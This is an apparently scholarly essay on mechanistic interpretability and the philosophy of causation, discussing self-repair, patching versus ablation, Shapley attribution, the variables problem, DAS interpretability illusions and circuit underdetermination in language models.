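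Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that no single percentage describes it. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, and the model predicted the next token better than before.

Some of this repair happens without a backup component taking over the head's work. Before computing the logits, a transformer applies layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. By a rough estimate, this alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Other repair comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also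 removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Under Woodward's distinctions, both descriptions can be true. If the later components respond normally, removing the head doesn't change the output, so the head is not a total cause of it. If an experimenter removes the head while holding those components at their original values, the output changes, so the head is a direct cause. Someone who plans to delete the head needs the first result, while someone who wants to know where the right name came from in the intact run needs the second, for the same reason that Suzy's rock counts as a cause even though Billy's would have broken the bottle without it.

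Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the label "backup" covers several different relationships. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so by this measure they were not substituting for them. Another backup did substitute for the name movers, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were absent. A further one hurt performance in the intact model (an effect of −0.36) but helped when the name movers were absent (0.24).

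This last head behaves unlike any AND or OR gate, whose output never falls when an input changes from 0 to 1. The same reversal occurs on a larger scale. Ablating the heads outside the 26-head circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is also ablated. The question of whether those heads help the model name the indirect object therefore has no answer until someone specifies the state of the circuit.

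### When a sum acts like a gate

Patching and ablation can disagree even without backups or gates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this for a network whose score is a sum of separate contributions. With two components, u and v, the example comes to

s = u + v

where the network answers "yes" if s is positive and "no" if it is negative. On one input u and v are both 1, so s = 2 and the answer is "yes". On another both are −0.5, so s = −1 and the answer is "no". Copying either component's value from the first input into the second gives s = 0.5, which flips the answer to "yes". Setting either component to zero on the second input gives s = −0.5, and the answer stays "no". A researcher who patches would report that each component can flip the answer, and one who ablates would report that neither is needed to keep it. The copy moves a component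 by 1.5 and the ablation by only 0.5.

A similar result came from a small transformer trained to look up values in a list, with the question put in two formats. Copying the output of one MLP layer from one format to the other flipped the answer in 85% of cases. With the corresponding directions removed from the layer's weights, the model still answered 57% of questions correctly in the format that had received the copies.

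The sum also shows that the type of gate can depend on the outcome. If the outcome is the score s, the network is an adder, because swapping either component between the two inputs, in either direction, changes s by 1.5. If the outcome is the answer, the network is an OR gate, because it says "yes" if at least one component is 1. Subtracting 1 from every score turns it into an AND gate. The score is then 1 with both components at 1 but −0.5 with only one, so both are needed for "yes". The components do the same thing in all three cases, and the OR gate becomes an AND gate because the margin for "yes" is smaller.

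This matters for experiments in which changing a group of components changes the answer. Yavuz describes an example from a 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons associated with the film, it answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability was 0.91. The control shows that these neurons matter more than random ones, but it doesn't show whether all 18 are necessary for the change or whether removing a different group would have the same effect.

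Yavuz studied those questions in three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using two-step riddles such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model must first identify Simba. For each riddle a model could solve, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model is given only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In this example, the answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of the 12 neurons, including the empty one.

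| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Riddles flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset, *Lion King* riddle | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range over riddles | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped riddles with two separate flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

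The flip rarely required disturbing all 12 neurons. In many riddles, disturbing either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough. These subsets are not backups for one another, because a backup would preserve "Scar" when an experimenter disturbed the other subset. The model prefers "Scar" only if both subsets are undisturbed, as in an AND gate, while disturbing either one is enough for "Simba", as in an OR gate. Whether the subsets look jointly necessary or individually sufficient therefore depends on which answer we want to explain.

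Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Of the 28 flipped riddles, 15 had a starting margin of less than 4 logits between the two answers, and 13 of those had separate subsets. Of the 13 riddles with larger margins, only 4 did. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after seeing some of the results, and because the riddles also differ in other ways.

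Two separate subsets of neurons can each flip the answer without any special redundancy in the network, because simply adding up the neurons' effects can produce the same pattern. The effects were close to additive, though groups generally had somewhat less effect than the sum of their members. If the effects added up exactly and all reduced the margin, two separate subsets could each flip the answer only if the whole group reduced the margin by more than twice its starting value. This is easier when the starting margin is small.

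Yavuz did not test the original 18 neurons, and patched neurons where Goodfire had removed them, so the result for the smaller models doesn't show how many of the 18 were necessary. A flip also doesn't prove that the patched neurons carry the name "Simba". Patching in values from an unrelated riddle reduced the margin substantially too, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar".

### Changing more than one component

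Researchers have proposed several remedies for tests that miss joint causes. Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising in a single search, which finds components that are either necessary or sufficient. At equal sizes, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone. Removing them damaged the model more, which suggests that they left out less of what the model uses. They also varied less across random seeds.

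The classification into gates is less secure because it depends on giving the noising and denoising circuits about the same number of connections. A larger noising circuit would make some ADDER connections look like AND. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that other gates exist. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, so changing one input alters the output from either starting point, and the method would classify the gate as an ADDER.

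Noising and denoising can both miss a joint cause when applied to one component at a time. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three components are 1, and all three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising one component leaves the other two at 1, and denoising one leaves the other two at 0, so the output doesn't change in either case. Every component scores 0 both ways, even though together they determine the output completely. An experimenter has to change two at once to detect their effect.

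Wang and colleagues built joint removal into their test of completeness. A circuit is complete if it and the full model perform similarly after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. A circuit with only one of two redundant paths fails, because removing that path disables the circuit but not the model. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so they could try only a sample. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences between the circuit and the model, but a search for large differences found one of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, although it reproduced most of the behaviour when no heads were removed.

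Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from a set of components already known to matter. For every other head, they compare the effect of ablating it in the intact model with its effect after that set has been ablated, and they rank the heads by the increase. In the toy network, ablating C changes nothing while B is present, but lowers m by 2 once B is set to 0. They also prove that a completely inactive backup can match an irrelevant component on every measurement in the intact model, so no score computed from that model alone could reliably distinguish the two.

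On the indirect-object task, their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method found heads tied to the name movers and not just heads that matter in a damaged network. It did less well beyond this circuit, where its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but with an average correlation of only 0.12.

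Joint ablation of this kind shows which components become important after a particular loss. Dividing the credit for the intact model's behaviour requires a different calculation. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. To apply it to a network, one starts from the corrupted run, restores the components one by one, and records how much each adds. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. In the toy network, A always adds 3. B adds 2 if it is restored before C and nothing if it is restored after, so its average is 1, and so is C's. K adds nothing, because it has the same value in both runs. The Shapley values add up to the full gap of 5, which neither the noising nor the denoising effects do.

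Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou published in 2020, averages a neuron's effects over many combinations of other neurons in this way. An exact calculation for n components needs the output for 2ⁿ combinations, so researchers have to rely on samples for all but small groups. The averaging also discards information about how the components work together:

| Output | Noising one component | Denoising one component | Shapley value of each |
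|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AND of two | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average of two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Majority of three | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Of the three methods, only the Shapley value detects every component in the table, but it is the same whether the components combine by OR, AND or a simple average. An engineer who wants to delete one component needs to know which, because the deletion would do no damage under OR and would destroy the output under AND. The equal split between B and C also depends on giving every ordering of the components the same weight, which nothing in the network requires. Treating B and C as a single component avoids having to divide their credit, since the pair scores 0.4 under noising, denoising and Shapley's method.

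## Which units count as components

Merging B and C into one component changed the toy network's ranking, even though the network itself stayed the same. An intervention always sets some variable, so researchers have to divide a system into variables before they can intervene on it. *The problem of variable choice* (2016) notes that many accounts of causation reach different conclusions about the same system when the variables change, yet it assumes that some choices of variables are better than others. Objectivists can accept that assumption if the better choices are better because of how the system works. If they are better only because they suit the investigator, a list of relevant components depends partly on the investigator and not only on the facts about interventions.

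### Scarlet, red, or red or tickled

Philosophers usually discuss the problem with an example from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and not at targets of any other colour. Someone shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. Tickling the pigeon or offering it food would also have made it peck, but nobody did either. Here are three explanations of the pecking:

- The target was scarlet.
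- The target was red.
- The target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone offered it food.

All three explanations cite something that passes Woodward's test, but most people find "red" the best. "Scarlet" adds a detail that made no difference, and the long alternative leaves open too much about what happened. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) asks why explanations at a middle level of detail seem just right.

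Yablo proposed proportionality, the idea that a cause should contain just enough detail to account for its effect. Woodward turned this into two requirements. An explanation should accurately describe the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and it should include nothing else, so that different values of the cause go with different values of the effect.

Let P be 1 if the pigeon pecks and R be 1 if the target is red, with both 0 otherwise. The equation P = R is accurate and includes no unnecessary detail. If S is 1 for scarlet and 0 for every other colour, P = S is inaccurate, because it implies that the pigeon would not peck at a crimson target. A variable with a separate value for every shade is accurate but too detailed, since scarlet and crimson have the same effect.

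Some philosophers make proportionality a condition for being a cause. Critics object that many good causal claims describe the cause in too much or too little detail. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, defends the condition by making it relative to such a domain. Woodward avoids the objection by treating proportionality as a measure of how good an explanation is. On his view, the scarlet colour was a cause of the pecking, but citing it explains less.

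### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality cannot do this work unless interventionists limit which variables people may use. The argument runs as follows:

1. Interventionists accept anything with at least two possible values as a variable, however contrived.
2. They must therefore accept a variable that is 1 if the target is scarlet and 0 if it is cyan. Its two values match pecking and not pecking exactly, so it is as proportional as "red". Anyone can build such a variable for any event, by pairing a minutely detailed description of what happened with one detailed alternative that would have changed the outcome. Proportionality alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the higher-level explanation.
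3. Interventionists could add a requirement of exhaustivity, on which the values of the cause must cover every circumstance that could produce the effect or its absence. This rules out the scarlet–cyan variable, which omits crimson and green.
4. But "red or not red" omits tickling and food. By the same requirement, the best explanation cites a variable that lumps together everything that could make the pigeon peck.
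5. Interventionists could then balance exhaustivity against stability. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red needs light, and food may need moving air to carry its smell, so the lumped variable needs more conditions than red alone. However, nothing prevents someone from building the conditions into the variable: "red in good light, or food in moving air, or ...". The result is proportional, exhaustive and perfectly stable.

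The final variable amounts to "the circumstances were such that the pigeon would peck", which explains almost nothing. So interventionists either have no reason to prefer high-level explanations or have to recommend nearly empty ones. The same problem arises in ecology, where a rise in the number of foxes may explain a fall in the number of rabbits. Under the exhaustivity requirement, ecologists would have to cite "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake".

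The toy network has a counterpart to the empty variable. Let V be 1 if the values of A, B, C and K make m positive, and 0 otherwise. Under all conditions, V is 1 exactly when the model gives the right answer, yet nobody would report V as the component responsible. Researchers must therefore be applying some limit on what counts as a component, even if they don't state it.

Franklin-Hall considers two sources for such a limit. One is metaphysical and uses David Lewis's idea of natural properties, admitting only variables that stand for them. But we would probably identify the natural properties by looking at which variables scientists already use. The other is practical. John Campbell proposed preferring variables that people can currently manipulate, but then the right level of explanation would change with the available tools. This proposal would also exclude very little in a neural network,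 because researchers can set any activation to any value.

The range of cases under discussion may also set a limit. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. If a laboratory had only a scarlet target and a cyan one, and nobody could obtain others, a model with the scarlet–cyan variable would cover every colour that mattered.

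### Two replies on behalf of interventionists

Blanchard rejects the fourth step. Interventionists explain an event in order to identify interventions that would have changed it. "Red" includes everything that the scarlet–cyan explanation provides, since changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red. But the lumped explanation leaves out some of what "red" provides. Let F be 1 if the target is red, or the pigeon is tickled, or it is fed. An intervention that sets F to 0 has to prevent all three. If we know only that F = 1 and that the pigeon pecks exactly when F = 1, we can't work out that changing the colour alone would have stopped the pecking, because the pigeon might also have been tickled.

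The two cases differ because colours exclude one another, but a pigeon can see red and be tickled at the same time. Blanchard therefore restricts exhaustivity to mutually exclusive alternatives. This blocks the argument for F but does not make "red" better than F, so Blanchard adds a principle of specificity. Other things being equal, an explanation is worse if it lumps the factor that made a difference together with separate factors that did not. Preventing a tickle that never happened would not have changed the pecking, so tickling does not belong in the variable.

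Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts that the scarlet–cyan variable is a counterexample to the old definition. He also accepts one from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If X = 3 and X = 22 both produce Y = 6, X = 3 can still legitimately explain Y = 6, so requiring different values to have different effects was too strict. His revised principle is to prefer explanations that more fully represent what the effect depends on.

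The new principle counts against lumping different causes into one variable. If someone blindfolds the pigeon, red targets no longer make it peck, but tickling still does. A diagram with separate arrows from colour, tickling and food to pecking represents this, and a single arrow from F does not. For Woodward, two variables of this kind are distinct only if every combination of their values is logically possible. Red and tickled pass this test, but scarlet and cyan fail it and so should be values of one variable.

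Woodward then explains when a coarser variable is good enough. A set of detailed variables is conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given a coarser variable, if no intervention on the details changes the effect while the coarser variable keeps its value. Once the target is red, changing its shade of red makes no difference to pecking. Similarly, if the temperature and other large-scale properties of a gas are fixed, rearranging its molecules makes almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour. Conditional irrelevance permits people to use the coarser variable but does not make it superior, because a complete table showing which shades lead to pecking would represent the dependence equally well.

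People's limitations affect which explanations they can produce. Woodward recalls that Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that describes electrons. For Woodward, an explanation has to exhibit what the effect depends on, and it isn't enough that someone could derive the effect in principle. By this standard, a file containing all of a network's weights does not explain the network's behaviour. But what people can calculate does not determine whether the details are irrelevant given the coarser variable.

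Conditional irrelevance alone would not exclude F, because once F is 1, which of the three factors was present makes no difference to the pecking. Woodward also needs the rule about distinct variables, and the toy network shows what each contributes. If M stands for max(B, C), B and C are irrelevant to m given M, so M is an adequate unit for predicting m. But an experimenter can set B and C separately, and a description that mentions only M omits what happens if one of them fails. Both descriptions are correct, but we can answer more questions with the one that includes B and C.

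### What belongs to the system

Another response to the variables problem is to accept that causation is relative to a set of variables. In the earlier example, where a second route through Z cancels the effect of X on Y, X is a cause of Y relative to a set that includes Z, but not relative to X and Y alone. Woodward's amended definition counts X as a cause either way. But someone who learned only that X is a cause in this sense wouldn't know how to change Y, because that requires holding Z fixed. If the purpose of causal knowledge is to guide manipulation, it makes sense to keep the reference to the set.

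Another, more general argument for relativity is that an intervention on a system has to come from outside it, so we have to distinguish the system from its surroundings. A description of the whole universe leaves nothing outside that could intervene. On this view people choose the boundary, but once they have drawn it, the results of interventions are objective.

This argument has less force for a neural network. The experimenter is outside the network and can include every number inside it, so no hidden Z need remain. But whether a cause is direct still depends on which variables the causal model includes. An early head can be a direct cause of a later one when the only variables are heads, and an indirect cause once the MLP layers between them are included. Including every number also leaves open how to group them into components.

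### Different coordinates for the same activations

Heads, neurons, directions and sparse-autoencoder features are not separate parts in the way that a match and dry leaves are. They are different ways of describing the same activations. A small example shows what depends on the choice. Suppose two neurons have activations n₁ and n₂, and the output is

m = n₁ + n₂

Both neurons are relevant to m. Now describe the same pair by its sum and difference, s = n₁ + n₂ and t = n₁ − n₂. The equation becomes

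m = s

and t is irrelevant. Nothing about the network has changed. To raise t by 2 and hold s fixed, an experimenter raises n₁ by 1 and lowers n₂ by 1, and both descriptions correctly predict that m will stay the same. They differ over what it means to change one component and leave the others alone. For this output s is the more economical unit, since the neurons are irrelevant given s. If another part of the network reads only n₁, neither s nor t alone determines what that part receives.

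Researchers look for such directions because a network may spread a concept over many neurons, each of which also has other roles. Replacing whole neurons could then miss the concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks instead for a direction, or a subspace made up of several directions, that carries a given piece of information. A training procedure adjusts the direction until swapping the activation along it between two inputs changes the model's answer as predicted. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are the activations on the source and receiving inputs, the patched activation is

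b + (v·a − v·b)v

where v·a measures how far a extends along v. The patch leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the network does not normally use the direction. They combine two perpendicular directions. A disconnected direction differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output. A dormant direction could affect the output but has the same value on both inputs. Their combination is

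v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

If the inputs differ by δ along the disconnected direction, patching along v moves the activation by δ/2 along both that direction and the dormant one. Movement along the disconnected direction has no effect, but movement along the dormant direction can produce the predicted answer. The patch uses information from the disconnected direction to activate a pathway through the dormant one, similar to the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues later studied.

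Their smallest example copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units. On every input the units have the values H₁ = x, H₂ = 0 and H₃ = x, and

output = 0·H₁ + 2·H₂ + 1·H₃

H₁ is disconnected, H₂ is dormant, and H₃ does the copying. Suppose the receiving input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table adds a third direction to the two that Makelov and colleagues contrast:

| Direction patched | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output | Can an input produce this state? |
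|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ and H₂ equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | No |
| H₃ alone | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | No |
| H₁ and H₃ equally | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

All three patches give 5, as though the input had been 5. Researchers who looked only at the output could not tell which direction normally carries x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. DAS produced a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names in indirect-object sentences, although that layer contributes very little to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does carry this information, and supported the claim with further experiments on the mechanism. They connect the problem to fact editing, where researchers change a layer's weights to make a model answer a factual question differently. Such an edit can work by activating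 a dormant pathway even if the layer never stored the fact, which may explain why edits succeed in layers where other methods don't detect the fact.

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They agree that the effect will be common in MLP layers but regard it as a fact about the geometry of activations. They also argue that the proposed test for an illusion rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether patching along the rest still works. When they apply it to H₃ alone, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5.

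That number depends on whether the direction is rescaled to length 1 after part of it is removed. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and patching along a shorter vector moves the activation less. Wu and colleagues suggest that rescaling would increase the apparent illusion, but in this network rescaling removes the illusion and returns the output to 5. Rescaling also raises the output for the suspect direction through H₁ and H₂ from 2.6 to 5. Their main point still holds in this example, because the test does not single out the suspect direction with or without rescaling.

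Wu and colleagues are also unconvinced by the GPT-2 experiment. They measure success by how often the patched model gives the predicted answer. For the MLP directions this was between 0% and 4.2% of the time, although the model solves the original task 91.6% of the time. They conclude that DAS had failed to find any relevant structure there. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much the patch reduced the average logit difference, which can fall considerably without changing many answers. The GPT-2 experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the small network that patching can produce a convincing false explanation. The small network is still enough to show that a successful patch does not identify the normal pathway.

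The remaining disagreement is partly about what a component has to do. Every direction in the table is a cause by Woodward's test. If the question is which unit transmits x on ordinary inputs, the weights and activations show that it is H₃, because H₁ has no effect and H₂ never varies. If researchers accept only patches that leave the network in a state it could reach on its own, they have to change H₁ and H₃ together, even though H₁ has no effect. Both criteria depend on facts about the network, but they select different units.

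### When the map does the work

DAS is limited to directions and subspaces, which are linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to causal abstraction without that restriction. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple algorithm and match its variables to parts of the network's activations. The match is good if changing a variable and changing the corresponding part of the network have corresponding results. An alignment map specifies which activations correspond to which values of the algorithm's variables.

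Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map can be arbitrarily powerful, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. For example, if a layer has a different state for every input, a sufficiently complicated map could identify the input from the state and calculate what the algorithm would have computed for it. The result would then count as something the layer contained, even though most of the computation took place in the map. With such a map, interventions no longer separate what a network uses from what an observer can decode, which was their purpose.

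This is the variables problem again. Defining the variables so that they already include the algorithm is like Franklin-Hall's last step, which puts all the circumstances of pecking into one variable. Both descriptions fit perfectly because almost anything would have fit.

The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps. Researchers justify this by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode features as directions in their activations. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and that without this restriction there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Whether a model encodes a given feature linearly is an empirical question, but researchers who accept only linear maps assume the answer before the experiment begins. Linearity also isn't a sufficient safeguard, since the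 suspect direction through H₁ and H₂ is linear.

### The return of the neuron

Neurons have a claim to be the natural units of an MLP because of the way it computes. In a simple version, each neuron receives a number and outputs it if it is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. For two neurons with inputs u and w, the summed output is

max(0, u) + max(0, w)

The result is 3 when u = 3 and w = −3, but 0 when both are 0. The sum u + w is 0 in both cases, so it cannot replace the separate inputs as a unit. The network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron individually, regardless of what we want to explain. There is no comparable reason to prefer the individual numbers in the residual stream, because one could rotate its coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the network computes, apart from some details of normalisation.

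For years the main argument against using neurons was that each one mixes unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations are treated separately. Researchers at Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

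These results weaken the case for replacing neurons with learned features in MLP layers. They don't show that each concept has its own neuron, because many neurons could each have the same single role. In the *Lion King* riddle, for instance, Yavuz had to change several neurons to flip the answer. Cammarata's estimate also counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units, so its units are not simply the architecture's neurons.

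*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) had already offered a pluralist alternative to the search for one true decomposition, in which several ways of dividing a network can be legitimate because they help to explain different things. The neuron results are compatible with pluralism. Neurons may be the best units for describing what an MLP layer computes, while a direction may be the best unit for describing what a later layer reads from it.

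Pluralism does not mean that any division will do. Intervening on any proposed unit can be described as a change to the model's activations, so researchers who use different units can translate their experiments and compare results. If one team predicts that a change to the activations will make the model output "is", and another predicts that the same change will leave the output as "are", at least one team is wrong.

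### Which limits the network sets

Some limits on variables depend only on facts about the network, such as whether an experimenter can set two units independently, whether a direction can affect any later computation, and which numbers pass separately through a nonlinear step. An objectivist can use these facts to reject some proposed units before anyone asks about a particular behaviour. For example, these facts rule out H₁ as an explanation of the copying network's output, but they still leave a very large number of possible directions in a real model.

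Other limits fit the question-relative view, because the facts determine whether a unit meets them only once someone has specified an outcome and a population of inputs. H₂ is dormant because no input to the small network makes it vary, but a direction in a language model may be dormant on indirect-object sentences and active on computer code. Conditional irrelevance likewise depends on the effect being explained, since the difference t was irrelevant to m but would matter to a part of the network that read only n₁.

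Researchers choose how complicated an alignment map may be, how many units an explanation may contain, and whether people must be able to name those units. Tests on the network can still show that a choice was bad, for example when a feature's label leads to false predictions about when the feature will be active.

Facts and choices are hardest to separate when a coarser unit works only approximately. Woodward acknowledges that complete conditional irrelevance is a limiting case. Suppose the output of the two neurons is m = s + 0.01t instead of m = s. Ignoring t now causes an error of 0.01 for each unit change in t. The size of that error is a fact about the network, but whether s is still an acceptable unit depends on how much error the researcher will tolerate.

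## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Two research teams may publish different circuits even if they agree on every choice discussed so far, namely the behaviour, the comparison values, the state of the other components, the units and the error they will accept. In the toy network, where m = 3A + 2·max(B, C) + 4K − 5, an ACDC-style search kept either A and B or A and C, depending on whether it tested B or C first.

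### Why two lists can differ

Sometimes the teams have asked different questions without noticing. A team that sets components to zero finds that K matters most, while a team that swaps values between two inputs finds that A does. Both are right, because causal relevance here is relative to the question each team asked.

In other cases one question has several equally good answers. Philosophers call this underdetermination. If we want two components that restore the clean output in the corrupted run, A and B are a correct answer, because together they raise m from −1 to 4, but A and C are also correct.

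Measurements can also be unstable. In an earlier example, B had a higher average score than A if inputs on which only B changes made up more than three eighths of the dataset. Suppose the true share of these inputs is 36%, so that A is ahead. We would expect 18 of them in a sample of 50, but a sample with 19 would put B ahead. The question has one right answer, and we would find it with a large enough sample.

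Only the case of different questions supports the question-relative view. Underdetermination is a problem for that view as well as for objectivism, because both hold that the facts decide what is relevant once the question is complete. Two experiments help to tell the cases apart:

| Source of the difference | Same settings, much more data | Each circuit tested on the other team's task |
|---|---|---|
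| Different questions | Each team keeps its own list | Each circuit does worse than on its own task |
| Several good answers | The lists may go on differing | Both circuits do equally well |
| Unstable measurement | The lists converge | Any advantage comes and goes between samples |

Underdetermination and instability often occur together. When several circuits are equally good, small accidents of sampling can decide which one a search returns.

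### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively, so they did not have to sample circuits. They kept the behaviour and the criteria for a good explanation fixed, so differences in the question could not account for their findings. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

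They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such labellings on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They then worked in the other direction, from two algorithms for XOR, and searched for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithms' steps do. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

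As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was then available for each task, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

Some of these explanations conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a neuron adds two earlier values, each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only 2, it is an AND gate. These labels conflict even though we know everything the neuron does, because the vocabulary of gates is too coarse to describe it. The 85 circuits are compatible as long as we claim only that each can compute XOR on its own. They compete once we also claim that each is how the whole network computes XOR.

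Running a circuit alone tests only whether it is sufficient. In the toy network, both two-component circuits fail a further test, in which we noise the circuit's components in the clean run. Noising A and B lowers m only to 1, because C keeps the maximum at 1. Noising A, B and C together lowers m to −1. The smallest set that passes both tests is therefore A, B and C.

Further tests also reduce the number of candidate circuits in trained networks, though not always to one. In an XOR network with only two neurons in each hidden layer, several circuits gave perfect answers in isolation, and comparing outputs on noisy or extreme inputs did not distinguish the two leading candidates. Interventions on single neurons slightly supported one of them. Patching whole circuits, and then everything outside them, supported it clearly. But these tests identified only a set of neurons, and the best ways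 of connecting those neurons still had identical scores.

### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for circuits that differ as much as possible from each other. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this mainly in GPT-2 small. They looked for sheaves, which are circuits that can do a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

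On the indirect-object task, Chen, Jin and colleagues found two sheaves, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. Only 96 connections belonged to both, which is 4.1% of those in at least one. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap between two good sheaves was between 5% and 11%. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a model will contain such alternatives. If each connection adds its own contribution to the output, there are so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets add up to nearly the same total. The small remaining difference doesn't change which name is chosen when the right name leads the wrong one by a comfortable margin.

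Another of their results casts doubt on their conclusion that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model's normal operation. Removing either sheaf from the full model leaves more than 90% of the other in place, yet the model then chooses the right name only about 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Either the 96 connections the sheaves share are essential, or the remaining sheaf works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Either way, they have not found two mechanisms that each perform the task independently in the intact model.

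A sheaf may even reach the right answer by a different method from the full model's. The smallest sheaf has three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP layer and a late attention head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The attention head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers. Nothing in the sheaf directs the head's attention, so the head would presumably attend evenly to the whole sentence and lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. That would usually give the right answer, whereas the full model's name movers get it by copying the right name.

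Chen, Jin and colleagues use the three connections to argue that not even a small core is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. The earlier majority-of-three example shows the same pattern.

Their other argument depends on changing the question. When they barred the search from using the three connections, it found no good sheaf for the whole task, but it did find good ones when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. In one group the right answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit that picks names by position could therefore succeed in either group without being able to identify an indirect object. The three connections may be unnecessary for each of these easier tasks and still be needed for the original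 one.

The strongest evidence against a core comes from repeated searches. In 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one sheaf appeared in all of them. However, a strict intersection shrinks quickly even when a core exists. If each search had a 90% chance of finding each core connection, only about 12% of the core would appear in all 20 sheaves, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The 11 shared connections also matter, because they are enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

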